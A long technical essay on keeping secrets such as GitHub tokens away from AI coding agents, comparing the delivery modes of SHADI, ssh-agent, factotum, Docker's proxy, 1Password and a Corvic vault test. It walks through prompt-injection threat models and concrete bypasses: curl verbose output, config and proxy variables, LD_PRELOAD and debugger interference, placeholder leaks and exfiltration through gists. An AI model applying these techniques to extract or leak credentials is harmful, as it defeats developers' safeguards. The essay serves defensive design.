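A debugger can also read the token if the operating system permits it. By default, Ubuntu and several other Linux distributions let an ordinary process debug only its own descendants. The test runner is a descendant of the agent, so it can't debug the agent. If an administrator has switched this restriction off, a malicious library in the tests may be able to copy the agent's memory. On macOS, the hardened runtime normally blocks debuggers, but the agent's developer has to enable it when signing the program.

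The Linux restriction blocks other programs under the same account from reading the agent's memory, but normally still lets them read the environment the agent started with. Process-scoped delivery therefore protects a token better than an environment variable does. A token in memory can still reach the disk if the agent crashes and the system saves a crash dump, or if Linux moves some of the agent's memory to swap space.

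### When the named program is the agent

AGNTCY's sample policy uses process-scoped delivery to give a session key to `avatar-agent`, which is itself an agent. The advantage over an environment variable depends on what the agent does with the secret.

If the coding agent's fixed code opens the pull request, the test runner, install scripts and MCP servers no longer inherit the token. If GitHub rejects a request and the model runs `printenv` to find out why, it sees an address and a used nonce. The leftover debugging messages that Chen and colleagues found in agent skills couldn't expose the token either, because a script running as a child process wouldn't have it. The model can still see the token if the agent's own code prints it, for example in an error message that includes the request header.

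Many coding agents instead let the model write git and curl commands. Those programs need the token, so the agent has to pass it to them, usually in an environment variable or a command-line argument, and most of the improvement is lost. Giving the variable only to git and curl is still better than letting every child process inherit it. But if the model can choose any git or curl command, it may be able to make one of them print the token or send it to another server.

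Process-scoped delivery leaves a readable secret in a process that acts on a language model's output. *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) argues that sandboxing an agent, restricting its network access and screening its requests are all pointless once it can read an API key. That objection applies to process-scoped delivery as well as to explicit disclosure, but it is too strong. A sandbox still protects the developer's other files, and a token in the agent's memory is harder for the model to print than one in the environment.

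AGNTCY's *SecOps Agent* suggests a reasonable way to divide secrets between its demonstration agent and a trusted child tool. The agent may need to receive the secret for joining a secure messaging group, because it has to join the group itself, but AGNTCY prefers to deliver the GitHub token to the tool. Process-scoped delivery suits the messaging secret well if the developer can add code to fetch it.

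## Delegated delivery: handing the secret to a child process and not to the agent

In delegated delivery, SHADI gives the GitHub token to the tool that contacts GitHub, and the coding agent that starts the tool never receives it. This suits agents that let the model write curl commands. Process-scoped delivery helps them very little because they have to pass the token to curl.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization by exposure" for the usual arrangement, in which a developer lets an agent act by placing a reusable secret, or something reusable derived from it, where the agent runs. Delegated delivery is meant to let the agent start an action without holding either.

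### The final-consumer rule

AGNTCY builds this mode on its final-consumer rule, which requires SHADI to deliver a secret "directly to the final authorized consumer process". The secret may not pass through a parent process or sit in an environment that unrelated programs inherit. For the pull request, the steps are:

1. The agent asks to start a tool, such as curl.
2. SHADI checks that the policy lets this tool receive this token for this action.
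3. SHADI verifies the tool's executable.
4. SHADI starts the tool, or controls how it starts.
5. SHADI delivers the token to the tool once.
6. The agent gets the tool's result. It doesn't get the token, an open descriptor or handle that contains it, or a "reusable fetch token" that it could exchange for it.

SHADI supports delegated delivery only on macOS and other Unix-like systems. On Windows, it can deliver a secret to the program it launches, but not to that program's children. AGNTCY's guide to its SecOps agent says the same rule applies on Windows, but that is still a goal.

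### The agent holds the address and the nonce

AGNTCY's diagram of the exchange seems to contradict the last of these steps. In it, SHADI launches the agent, opens a channel and gives the agent the broker's address and the nonce. The agent then starts the tool, which presents the nonce to the broker and receives the token. The nonce is all the tool has to present, and the agent holds it too, so it looks a lot like a fetch token.

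The diagram and the rule are compatible because the broker accepts the nonce only once and also checks which program is making the request. If the agent presents the nonce itself, its path doesn't match the approved tool's path, and the broker should refuse.

The nonce therefore only keeps out programs that weren't part of the launch. Protection against the agent comes from the path, the optional hash and the broker's ability to identify the process at the other end of the connection.

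Identifying that process is harder than in process-scoped delivery, where SHADI starts the program and so has its process ID. If the agent starts the tool, SHADI may not have the ID until the process connects. A compromised agent could then try the `exec` trick, connecting first and replacing itself with curl before the broker checks. SHADI could prevent this by starting the tool itself, which AGNTCY's written steps allow but its diagram doesn't show. According to AGNTCY, the code that verifies the child is in `trusted_secret_delivery.rs`, which is a good place to start for anyone planning to rely on this mode.

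AGNTCY also doesn't specify whether the broker checks who started the tool. The test runner normally inherits the address and the nonce from the agent, so a malicious library in the tests has both. The library can't pass the path check, but it can run the approved copy of curl with arguments it chooses. If the broker checks only curl, that process can receive the token.

Releasing the token only once limits such an attack to one attempt, but it may also limit the agent to one use. The pull-request task has two authenticated steps, uploading the branch and opening the pull request. An operator can approve several tools in one rule, but AGNTCY's diagram shows the broker closing the channel after the first delivery. Its documentation doesn't explain how a second tool, or a second run of the same tool, would get the token, so it is safest to assume that one tool has to do both steps in one run.

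### What a parent can do to its child

On Linux, the agent can interfere with a tool without changing the tool's file. A parent process can set variables in its child's environment, including `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes most programs load an extra library when they start. The agent could use it to load its own code into the real curl. The path and hash would still match, and the code could read the token.

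The agent can also use a debugger to get the secret, because the Linux restriction that keeps the test runner from debugging the agent still lets the agent debug its own children, including curl. Landlock, the kernel feature behind SHADI's Linux sandbox, doesn't normally stop a process from debugging another process in the same sandbox. Both attacks take more work than running `printenv`, but a coding agent can write the code for them.

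macOS protects its own copy of curl much better. It ignores the equivalent of `LD_PRELOAD` for programs that come with the system, and it stops debuggers from attaching to them.

On Linux, a developer who writes a tool for this purpose can build it to load no outside libraries, so `LD_PRELOAD` has no effect. Before requesting the token, the tool can also block debuggers and confirm that none is already attached.

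### What the curl rule allows

Adapted to the pull-request task, AGNTCY's example of a delegated rule looks like this, with a placeholder for the hash:

```json
"process_secret_policy": [
  {
    "program": "/Users/dev/bin/coding-agent",
    "children": ["/usr/bin/curl"],
    "child_sha256": ["(64 hexadecimal digits)"],
    "secret": "github/token",
    "actions": ["delegate-to-child"],
    "name": "github-token",
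    "fd_env": "GITHUB_TOKEN_FD"
  }
]
```

`program` is the agent that may request the delivery, and `children` lists the tools that may receive the token. The rule has no field for curl's arguments or for the server it contacts, so the agent chooses both.

Suppose curl receives the token and puts it in the header of each request. A stranger who injects instructions into a bug report can get the agent to point curl at the stranger's server, which then receives the token. The agent can also add `--verbose`, which makes curl print the headers it sends. That output goes back to the agent, so the token enters the model context.

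The agent can also set these options without using the command line. Curl reads a configuration file, `.curlrc`, when it starts, and the agent can set an environment variable that makes curl look for this file in a folder the agent controls. Other variables set the proxy curl uses and the certificates it trusts. By setting both, an attacker could place a server between curl and GitHub and read the encrypted request.

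In all these cases, the broker has delivered the token to the right program. The path and the hash show that the program is curl, but curl is designed to let its user send any data to any server.

AGNTCY's full sample policy also lists curl under `block_command`, which appears to forbid the program that the rule approves. SHADI checks this list only before it launches a program, so the entry stops an operator from launching curl directly under SHADI but doesn't stop `secops-agent` from starting curl later. An operator who adds a command to the list to keep the agent from running it may therefore get no protection.

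### How curl would get the token

Standard curl can't request a secret from SHADI's broker in this mode either. AGNTCY names the variables that hold the address and the nonce, but doesn't publish the request format or a client program that sends the request. Its programming guide covers reading secrets from the store, but lists no function for fetching one from the broker. The curl rule shows policy syntax, but a developer can't use it as it stands.

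A developer could write a wrapper that fetches the token and starts curl. The rule would then have to name the wrapper, because the wrapper receives the token from SHADI. The wrapper can pass the header to curl through standard input, which keeps the token out of the list of running processes. But if it forwards the agent's arguments unchanged, the agent can still use `--verbose` or name another server.

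Several other projects already get secrets into unmodified programs. With secretsh, an open-source command-line tool, the agent writes a command with a placeholder for the secret. The tool replaces the placeholder with a value from a `.env` file, runs the command and removes the secret from what the command prints. According to its documentation, secretsh doesn't protect the `.env` file, hide the secret from the child process or remove the secret from files the child writes. The agent could therefore get the secret by telling curl to save its log to a file and then opening the file.

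*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit for building coding agents that takes a similar approach with environment variables. Its shell tool searches each command for the names of stored secrets, exports only the secrets it finds named there, and masks their values in the output. A test runner therefore gets no GitHub token unless the command names the token. This is better than exporting the token for a whole session, but the model writes the command and so controls which programs get which secrets.

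An example in Scarab's *Using Secrets in Agents*, part of the documentation for another agent runtime, has the same weakness. The runtime puts an API key in the environment of a sandboxed shell, which runs a curl command. The agent supplies the shell's code, so it can replace that command with one that sends the key elsewhere.

All three projects filter the child's output for the secret. *The model is trusted-but-verified, not adversarial*, a design note for an agent extension, calls this kind of filter a backstop against accidents. The extension's filter detects a secret in its original form and in two common encodings but, according to the note, a hostile model could use a different encoding or send the secret to an outside server. A simple filter that looks for the whole value would probably also miss a long token in the output of curl's `--trace` option, which prints each request in rows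 of 16 bytes and so splits the token across several lines.

### Rules about arguments

The coding agent Cursor has permission rules that match a command together with its arguments, so a developer could allow curl only when its arguments begin with `https://api.github.com/`. Claude Code also has fine-grained permissions.

Curl accepts the same request in many forms. This rule would reject a legitimate command that puts an option before the address. It would also allow a command that lists GitHub first and an attacker's server second, if the rule's wildcard covers the rest of the line. Curl contacts every address it is given and by default sends the same custom headers to each. The developer can add more patterns, but would soon have to keep adding them, just as Hardy's engineers would have had to keep extending their list of forbidden files.

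According to UT Austin's lecture slides on agent permissions, another limit of such rules is that they govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start. If the agent may run the project's tests, the tests can run curl with any arguments. SHADI's broker can identify the process that requests the token, so it is better placed to control delivery, but it would need to deliver the token to a program that is safe with any arguments.

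### A tool that only opens pull requests

A safer child than curl is a small program that does one job. For the running example, it could be a compiled tool called `open-pr`, installed where the agent can't overwrite it. The operator names it in `children` instead of curl. The agent supplies a branch name, a title and a description, and the tool controls everything else:

| Part of the exchange | Who sets it | What the tool does |
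|---|---|---|
| Server | The tool's author | Connects only to `api.github.com` and follows no redirects |
| Repository | The operator | Reads the name from a file the agent can't change |
| Branch | The agent | Accepts only names that start with `agent/` |
| Title and description | The agent | Limits the length and treats both as plain text |
| Token | SHADI | Uses it only in the request header |
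| Output | The tool | Returns only the pull request's number or a short error code |

The tool should check its inputs before it fetches the token, so it can reject a mistaken request without loading the token into memory or using up the single release. It should also ignore proxy and certificate settings in its environment, because the agent could have set them. When GitHub returns an error, the tool should print its own short message, because a full error report might include the request header.

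Uploading the branch needs more care, because it is risky for the tool to run `git push` in the agent's working folder. Before a push, git can run a script from the repository called a pre-push hook. The agent can write this script, and it would run as a descendant of the tool, possibly with the token in its environment. Git also reads settings from the repository, and one of them can redirect the push to another server. The tool can avoid both problems by sending the changes through GitHub's API, or by running git from a clean copy of the repository with its own settings.

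*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) applies the same principle to web requests in general. A local broker accepts only requests that fit a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields and values. The broker then sends the request itself, but a child tool could check its inputs against a schema in the same way. The paper describes a Rust prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

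The main drawback is the work of writing and reviewing such tools. An agent that also comments on bugs and merges changes needs more tools, or one tool with more functions, and each function gives an attacker something else to misuse. Even `open-pr` can submit a pull request that the developer never wanted. But if it works as intended, neither the agent nor a malicious test library can use it to obtain the token or send it to another server.

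### Which servers the child can reach

Network rules are a second defence for `open-pr` in case the tool has a bug, but with curl they may be the only barrier between the token and an attacker's server. SHADI's default network rules are a weak barrier.

Those defaults restrict ports but not remote hosts, while the optional `--watch-policy` proxy also checks host names. The same policy entry therefore has different effects, as AGNTCY documents:

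| Policy entry | Default on macOS | Default on Linux | With `--watch-policy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `api.github.com:443` | Port 443 on any host | Port 443 on any host | Port 443 on that host |
| `api.github.com` | SHADI refuses to launch | SHADI refuses to launch | Any port on that host |
| `127.0.0.1:47357` (the same machine) | That port on the same machine | That port on any host | Reachable without the proxy |

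Under the default rules, an operator who writes `api.github.com:443` lets curl send the token to nearly any website. On older Linux systems, the rules may not restrict the network at all. AGNTCY gives kernel 5.19 as the minimum for network filtering, but Landlock gained this ability in kernel 6.7.

The proxy is well worth switching on, but the operator should first check that the kernel blocks connections that bypass it. SHADI uses environment variables to tell programs about the proxy, and the agent can remove those variables or tell curl to ignore them. If SHADI's Linux rules allow the proxy's port number on any host, as they do for other local entries by default, an attacker could run a server on that port and curl could reach it directly. AGNTCY doesn't discuss this case.

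`--watch-policy` also creates a control socket that lets other programs change the policy while the agent runs, including the list of hosts that the proxy allows. AGNTCY doesn't describe any check on who sends these changes. The agent normally runs under the same account as SHADI, so the operator should test whether the agent can connect to this socket from inside the sandbox.

SHADI's separate launcher for Python agents also checks host names, using code loaded into Python. AGNTCY calls this check a best-effort guard, and it has no effect on curl, which isn't a Python program. On Windows, SHADI can block the network completely but doesn't apply the list of allowed hosts.

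These rules cover the whole sandbox, including the agent and all its children. If the agent has to reach its model provider, curl can reach that provider too, so the operator can't limit curl to GitHub with the network rules alone.

### Dividing SecOps's secrets

AGNTCY uses its SecOps agent to show how an operator might choose a mode for each secret. SecOps handles GitHub's security alerts, exchanges messages with other agents and calls a language model, so it needs credentials for three services.

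AGNTCY would let the agent hold the messaging secret if necessary, but would give the GitHub token to a trusted tool or a narrow web client. It considers the model provider's key at high risk of theft through prompt injection and prefers an adapter that keeps the key and makes the calls for the agent.

Whether a secret goes to a child process or to the agent depends on which program has to make the authenticated connection. A tool can open a pull request and exit, and the agent needs only the pull request's number. A messaging session stays open while the agent talks to its peers, so moving the secret out of the agent would mean moving the whole connection to another program.

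A tool like `open-pr` would fit well into SecOps, which can already save proposed pull requests in `secops_pending_prs.json` for a person to approve later with a separate command. If only that command received a token with write access, the agent could prepare fixes but not publish them. The command should show the person exactly what it is about to submit, because the file is in a folder where the agent works and could change after the person has read it. SecOps would still need access to the alerts, which a second tool could provide with a read-only token.

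The published demonstration doesn't follow this advice, because the SecOps process itself fetches the GitHub token. In AGNTCY's setup instructions, the developer exports the token as `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a terminal, imports it into SHADI and then starts the agent. If the developer does this in one terminal, the agent also inherits the token as an ordinary environment variable, unless the developer removes the variable before starting the agent.

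## Letting the agent use a secret it never receives

Delegated delivery keeps the GitHub token from the coding agent but puts it in a process that the agent starts, and on Linux a parent process can interfere with its child in several ways. Mediated use prevents this because a component that the agent can't access keeps and uses the token.

### ssh-agent: signatures on request

Developers have long worked this way with SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections to other machines. GitHub accepts SSH instead of a token for uploading code. The developer creates a pair of keys, gives GitHub the public one and loads the private one into ssh-agent, a background program unrelated to AI.

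When the coding agent runs `git push`, git starts `ssh`, which connects to GitHub. To log in, `ssh` needs a signature on data that includes an identifier unique to that connection. It sends the data to ssh-agent through a Unix domain socket, whose address it finds in the `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` environment variable. ssh-agent signs the data and returns the signature, and GitHub checks it with the public key.

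*SSH Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) specifies for the IETF how clients communicate with ssh-agent. A client can load a key, remove one or request a signature from one already loaded, and ssh-agent sends messages only in response to a client's request. According to OpenBSD's manual page, *ssh-agent.1*, ssh-agent never sends a private key over the channel that carries these requests.

If the model prints everything that `ssh` received, an attacker gets only a signature that works for one connection. A bearer token has no such protection, because a program must send the token itself to use it.

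ssh-agent is much less strict about who may request a signature. Any process that runs under the developer's account and can reach the socket may do so, including the test runner, which inherits the socket's address. A malicious library in the tests can't copy the key, but it can upload code to every repository that the key opens. The developer can load the key with `ssh-add -c`, which makes ssh-agent ask for confirmation before each signature. The prompt can't show what the program will do once it has logged in.

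### factotum: one process for many kinds of login

In *Security in Plan 9*, Cox, Grosse and colleagues (2002) extended this idea from SSH to eight login protocols. Each user of Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs, has a process called factotum that holds the user's keys and performs the part of each login that requires them.

Suppose a mail program logs in with APOP, an old protocol for collecting mail. The server sends text that it will use only once. The mail program forwards the text to factotum, which combines it with the user's password, hashes the result and returns the hash. The mail program then relays the hash to the server. It never has the password, and it needs no cryptographic code of its own.

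Cox and colleagues kept this code out of a shared library because a library runs in the same memory as the program that uses it, so the program can bypass the library's rules by accident or on purpose. SHADI's session check has this weakness, since it runs inside the application that requests the secret. Cox and colleagues also changed the Plan 9 kernel for factotum so that a process can stop all others, even those of the same user, from reading its memory.

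Factotum gives a program the password itself only when the service accepts nothing but a plain password and the user has tagged the key `proto=pass`. A GitHub token would need the same exception, because a request to GitHub's API must contain the token itself, not a hash or signature computed from a one-time challenge. To keep the token from curl, the trusted component that holds it must therefore also send the request.

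### SHADI's unfinished actions

AGNTCY's policy language can accommodate all of these designs. The `sign` and `authenticate` actions let a process request an operation that uses a secret without receiving the secret, much as ssh-agent and factotum do. The `use` action is broader and could cover a component that sends a request with the GitHub token.

SHADI doesn't appear to carry out `sign`, `authenticate` or `use` yet. AGNTCY makes `sign` and `authenticate` conditional on support from an unnamed "platform integration". AGNTCY's *SHADI*, a README file from March 2026, assigns `use` to "narrower future mediation patterns". An operator who follows AGNTCY's advice to keep the model provider's key in an adapter therefore has to build the adapter or get one elsewhere. SHADI's `--watch-policy` proxy would be a natural place for the adapter, but AGNTCY documents it only as a check on host names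 and ports.

### Docker Sandboxes: a placeholder inside, the token outside

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in isolation on a developer's machine, already has such an adapter. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox. Docker's agent definitions specify which requests the proxy matches and which header it writes, and the developer supplies the header's value.

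For the pull request, the developer stores the GitHub token once with `sbx secret set -g github`, which puts it in the operating system's keychain. The steps are then:

1. Docker starts the agent in a sandbox where `GITHUB_TOKEN` contains a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`.
2. The agent runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, to open the pull request.
3. `gh` finds a value in the variable, puts it in the request header and sends the request.
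4. The proxy intercepts the request and sees that it is going to `api.github.com`, which belongs to the `github` service.
5. The proxy fetches the real token on the host, writes it over the placeholder in the header and forwards the request.
6. GitHub's answer comes back through the proxy to `gh`, and the agent reads it.

`gh` needs no changes, which is a big advantage over SHADI's broker. If the model runs `printenv`, it sees only `proxy-managed`.

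However, the proxy selects a credential by the request's destination, and Docker describes no check on which process in the sandbox sent the request. Docker also says that the proxy adds the real credential whatever the variable's value. Any process in the sandbox can therefore use the token, though none can steal it. For example, a malicious library in the test suite can send GitHub a request, and the proxy will authenticate it. SHADI's broker would refuse to give that library the token.

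Docker offers an experimental alternative for services that don't fit this pattern, such as those that expect the key in the request body. The developer names a domain and a variable, and Docker generates a placeholder like `sbx-cs-` followed by random characters. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request to that domain.

For uploads over SSH, Docker forwards the developer's ssh-agent into the sandbox. Processes there can request signatures but can't read the key. If the signing key is loaded, they can also sign commits in the developer's name. The sandbox's network policy still controls which servers they can reach.

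The developer can accidentally undo some of this protection by keeping a token in the shell environment. The proxy accepts that token as a fallback, but other programs under the same account can read it. When the developer replaces a token, a new global secret applies only to sandboxes that Docker creates afterwards, while a secret stored for one sandbox takes effect there immediately.

### Why the proxy has to decrypt the request

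`gh` contacts GitHub over HTTPS, which encrypts each request with the TLS protocol. An ordinary proxy receives an instruction to connect to `api.github.com` and then passes encrypted bytes back and forth, so it can't read or change the header.

A proxy that adds a token has to terminate TLS, meaning the encrypted connection from `gh` ends at the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, changes the header and opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub. Normally, `gh` would reject the proxy as an impersonator, because the proxy has no certificate for GitHub from an authority that `gh` trusts. The operator therefore creates a private certificate authority for the proxy and adds it to the sandbox's trusted authorities, so that the proxy can issue itself a certificate for `api.github.com` that `gh` accepts.

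Anyone who steals that authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust the authority. The key therefore has to stay outside the sandbox, and only the sandbox should trust the authority. If the developer installs the certificate for the whole laptop, a thief with the key could also intercept the developer's own banking traffic.

The proxy must also check GitHub's real certificate, because `gh` no longer receives it. If a programmer has switched that check off, perhaps to silence an error during testing, someone on the network can pose as GitHub and receive the real token.

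Even a proxy that works correctly reads everything it decrypts, including the developer's source code and, if it also adds the model provider's key, the agent's whole conversation with the model. Because the proxy can use the credentials of several services, a flaw in it may expose far more than a flaw in a tool that only opens pull requests.

Programs that keep their own list of certificate authorities need separate configuration to work behind such a proxy, and a program that accepts only one particular certificate won't connect through it.

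### Anthropic's guidance and the alternatives to interception

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for operators of Claude Code and the company's toolkit for building agents, recommends a similar proxy. The agent sends requests without credentials, and the proxy adds them outside the agent's security boundary. The proxy can also log every request and restrict which addresses the agent may contact.

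The proxy doesn't need to decrypt calls to the model if operators set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to its local address, because Claude Code then sends those requests to it unencrypted. The proxy adds the key and forwards the requests to Anthropic over an encrypted connection. AGNTCY recommends this adapter for model-provider keys, and it needs no private certificate authority.

For a service such as GitHub, Anthropic's alternative is a custom tool that passes the agent's command to a service outside the boundary, which then contacts GitHub with the token. The `open-pr` program could run this way, under a different account or on the host. The agent would no longer start the process that holds the token, so it couldn't load a library into that process or attach a debugger to it. Somebody has to write a tool for each kind of action, as with delegated delivery, whereas a decrypting proxy works with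 any web service.

A proxy protects only the traffic that reaches it. Curl, git, pip and npm normally use the proxy set in environment variables, but Node's `fetch` function ignores those variables by default. In Anthropic's hardened container, Docker's `--network none` option removes the network and leaves a socket to the proxy as the only way out, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect.

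A proxy that decrypts traffic can also block domain fronting, in which a program names an approved host in the visible part of the connection and a different one in the encrypted request. If both sites use the same hosting network, the request can reach the unapproved one. A decrypting proxy can compare the two names and refuse the request if they differ. Simpler proxies can miss the mismatch. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, for example, by default checks only the host name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the connection.

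Docker's and Anthropic's proxies don't help much when a program has to compute with the secret. Some services require a signature computed from the request and a secret key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is wrong. The proxy would have to understand the service's signing method and sign the request itself. Kortix, which runs agents in hosted sandboxes, offers placeholders as an experimental feature for HTTPS calls. It still supplies the real value for other protocols and for secrets "the agent must compute with".

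### Two 1Password products, one of them delivery

In May 2026, 1Password extended its partnership with OpenAI to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* reports 1Password's claim that the integration keeps secrets out of prompts, code and the model's context. After the user approves, a new MCP server has the secret injected into an authorized process for one execution or session, without writing it to disk.

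This counts as delivery because a process on the agent's side receives the real value. In 1Password's demonstration, Codex builds an online bookshop that takes payments through Stripe. The code contains a placeholder for the Stripe key, and the user adds the real key to 1Password, where Codex can't see it. But the shop needs the real key to charge a card, and Codex writes the shop's code. If the authorized process is the shop, an injected instruction could have Codex add a line that prints the key or sends it away the next time the shop runs. Checking the process wouldn't help, because it would be the one the user approved.

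1Password for Agents is closer to mediated use. 1Password (2026) announced it in October for personal agents that sign in to websites, and named Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners. When the agent reaches a login form, it proves its identity to 1Password with a digital key. The user sees which login the agent requests and why, and approves or refuses on their own device. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the form directly without sending the password to the agent.

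1Password says the agent never sees the password. This is true only if something stops the agent from reading the form after 1Password fills it in. An agent that can run its own code in the page could normally read a password field, and the announcement doesn't explain how 1Password prevents this.

Once the login succeeds, the website also gives the browser a new secret, usually a session cookie. The browser sends this piece of text with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. A session cookie is typically a bearer credential, which means anyone who has it can use it. If the agent can read the browser's cookies, it can leak one, and a thief can use the account until the session ends. The thief still doesn't have the password, which matters a great deal if the user has reused it elsewhere.

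This method could help with the phishing in *CredLeakBench*, where most models regularly typed passwords into the wrong site. Password managers normally offer a login only on the site it belongs to. If 1Password applies that rule to agents, it could withhold the password from a phishing site even when a convincing message has fooled the model. The user's approval is a weaker defence against a clever injection, because the agent presumably supplies the stated reason for the login.

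### The Corvic vault experiment

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports one of the few direct tests of mediated use. Five researchers at Corvic AI tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. For each outside service, the vault stores a record called a connector, which contains the service's address, the credential and the header used to send the credential. Code the agent runs receives only the connector's name, and the platform adds the credential to requests for that connector's address.

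The researchers ran Python code in Corvic's sandbox with one connector at a time, either GitHub or FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data service. They looked for credentials in environment variables, in 12 files where programs often keep them, and in the places where platforms mount secrets. They also tried to get an identity from the cloud provider, which could have replaced the vault's credentials.

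A sandbox with no network connection would pass most such tests, so the researchers added controls. As a positive control, a request to GitHub had to succeed. As negative controls, they sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, and to unrelated services that require a login. The vault passed if the echoed request contained no credential and the unrelated services returned missing-credential errors.

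All 16 probes had the expected result. GitHub recognised the account although the code had supplied no credential and had prepared a request with no authorization header. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables held anything that looked like a secret. The echo services returned no token, and OpenAI's service rejected a request because it had no key. Requests for a cloud identity timed out after six seconds.

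The FRED connector didn't work because it was set to send the key in a header, while FRED reads it from the web address. FRED therefore returned a missing-key error. The researchers scored function separately from security, so this failure didn't lower the perfect security score. They point out that the connector at least disclosed nothing.

The failure also weakens the FRED half of the experiment. Without a successful login, we can't tell whether the vault withheld a usable credential from the echo services or never sent one anywhere. The GitHub run has both kinds of control, but it tested only two echo services and one unrelated service.

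The researchers are open about the study's limits. They ran no repeated trials and didn't test:

- chains of redirects, in which one server sends the client on to another
- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a host name
- the capture of a login token while the vault renews it
- MCP sessions or browser tools
- an approved service that an attacker has taken over

They also didn't check how the vault encrypts stored tokens, separates customers, controls administrators' access or keeps its logs. Redirects are probably the most important omission. If an approved service redirects a request and the vault sends the credential to the new address, an attacker may be able to collect it there.

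The study is decent evidence that one product kept a single GitHub token out of the obvious places on the day of the test. The probes were fixed programs, so the experiment doesn't measure how a model behaves under prompt injection. The researchers say the most valuable next step is to run an established injection benchmark against a vault.

### Misuse without theft

Cox and colleagues recognised in 2002 that an attacker who took over the right process couldn't read the user's keys but could have factotum log in with them. Similarly, when a coding agent works behind a proxy, an attacker who hides instructions in a bug report can't get the GitHub token, but the agent can still make any request the token permits.

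Docker suggests storing the token that `gh` already uses. This is convenient, but the token usually covers every repository the developer can reach. The agent could use it to merge a malicious change or delete a branch. In a repository that the developer administers, the agent could also invite the stranger's account as a collaborator. If the stranger accepts, they keep their access even after the developer revokes the token.

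The agent can also send out data. The standard permissions for `gh` include creating gists, short files that GitHub can publish, so the agent could copy private source code into a public gist. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist. A request to GitHub to publish a gist looks much like a request to open a pull request.

An attacker might include their own GitHub token in the injected instructions so that the agent uploads files to a private area of the attacker's account. Docker's standard method of inserting credentials should prevent this, because the proxy overwrites the header with the developer's token. Its experimental method replaces only the placeholder, so a request with the attacker's token would presumably pass unchanged.

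An approved service can return the secret to the agent in its response, even though the proxy adds the token only after the request has left the sandbox. If the service has a debugging page that displays the headers it received, a response from that page brings the token into the model context. Web servers once commonly supported TRACE, a request type that echoes the request, and many administrators have disabled it for this reason. Corvic's echo services don't test this case, because the vault had no credential for their addresses.

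Docker's experimental method creates a more direct route for leaking the secret. The agent can read the placeholder, and the proxy replaces it anywhere in a request to the chosen domain. If the developer used this method for GitHub, an injected instruction could have the agent write the placeholder in the pull request's description. The proxy would then send GitHub the real token as text to publish. The standard method avoids this for GitHub because it writes the token only to the header. If a service needs the experimental method, the operator should check whether that service stores or displays any text the agent sends.

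The Corvic researchers also conclude that a vault does little about misuse. They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the score for indirect prompt injection falls only from 25 to 12, and for a connector with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' opinions about their own product, but the order is plausible.

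### Limiting what the proxy will send

A narrower token would prevent some of this misuse, and the proxy can impose further limits. The Corvic researchers recommend fixed rules, outside the model, that check each request's host, method, path and contents. For the pull request, the proxy could let the agent create pull requests in one repository and refuse to add the token to any other request.

A proxy can't always restrict an agent's GitHub actions by request path. GitHub's older REST interface has a separate path for each kind of action, so a rule can allow pull requests and block invitations. But `gh` opens pull requests through the newer GraphQL interface, which receives almost every kind of action at one path. The proxy has to parse the body of each GraphQL request to identify the action, or the operator has to block GraphQL and give the agent a tool that uses REST.

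The operator can also require a person's approval for some requests. Factotum has a `confirm` setting for this, which Cox and colleagues intended for keys such as those to a bank account. Approving the use of a key is weaker than approving an action, because a developer who approves the use of a GitHub key doesn't know whether the agent is about to open a pull request or delete a branch. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a research protocol in which the user approves a standard description of one operation, and the component that holds the credential executes only an operation that matches it.

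## What an attacker gains in each mode, and how scope and lifetime limit it

An attacker who takes over part of the pull-request task may get a copy of the GitHub token or only be able to use it. In the table, "copy" means the attacker can use the token from any machine until it expires or someone revokes it. "Use" means the attacker can make authenticated requests until the session ends but can't copy the token. The table assumes an ordinary bearer token and a broker that works as AGNTCY documents it.

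| Mode | The model follows injected instructions | Hostile code runs inside the agent process | Another program runs as the same user | The child tool or proxy is compromised | The operating system is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit disclosure | Copy, if the model can run commands | Copy, as soon as the agent starts | Copy, if it inherits the agent's environment or can read it | Copy, if the tool inherits the variable | Copy, as soon as the agent starts |
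| Process-scoped delivery | Use, if only the agent's fixed code handles the token; otherwise a copy | Copy, if it runs before the agent discards the token | Nothing, if it can't read the keychain or the agent's memory | Nothing, if the agent never passes the token on | Copy, once the broker reads the token |
| Delegated delivery | Use, if the tool does one fixed job; a copy, if the tool is curl | Use, if the tool also resists interference by its parent; otherwise a copy | At most use, if it can't read the keychain and the tool resists interference | Copy, once SHADI delivers the token | Copy, once the broker reads the token |
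| Mediated use | Use, if GitHub never returns the token in a response | Use, on the same assumption | Use, if it can reach the proxy but not the proxy's store | Copy of every credential the proxy can fetch | Copy, if the proxy runs on that machine; otherwise use |

### The less obvious results

When another program runs under the developer's account, whether it can get the token depends more on the keychain than on SHADI. A malicious program that the developer installed earlier runs outside SHADI's sandbox, and on a typical Windows or Linux desktop it can read the token from the unlocked keychain without contacting the broker. The macOS keychain would probably refuse access or prompt the developer. But the program might be able to run SHADI with the `--inject-keychain` flag and name itself as the command to launch. If SHADI created the keychain item, macOS would let SHADI read the token,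 and SHADI would pass it to the program. The test runner is easier to contain than this program because it inherits the agent's sandbox, which can block access to the keychain.

A malicious plugin gets a copy of the token under both process-scoped delivery and explicit disclosure, so only the other two modes can protect the token from it.

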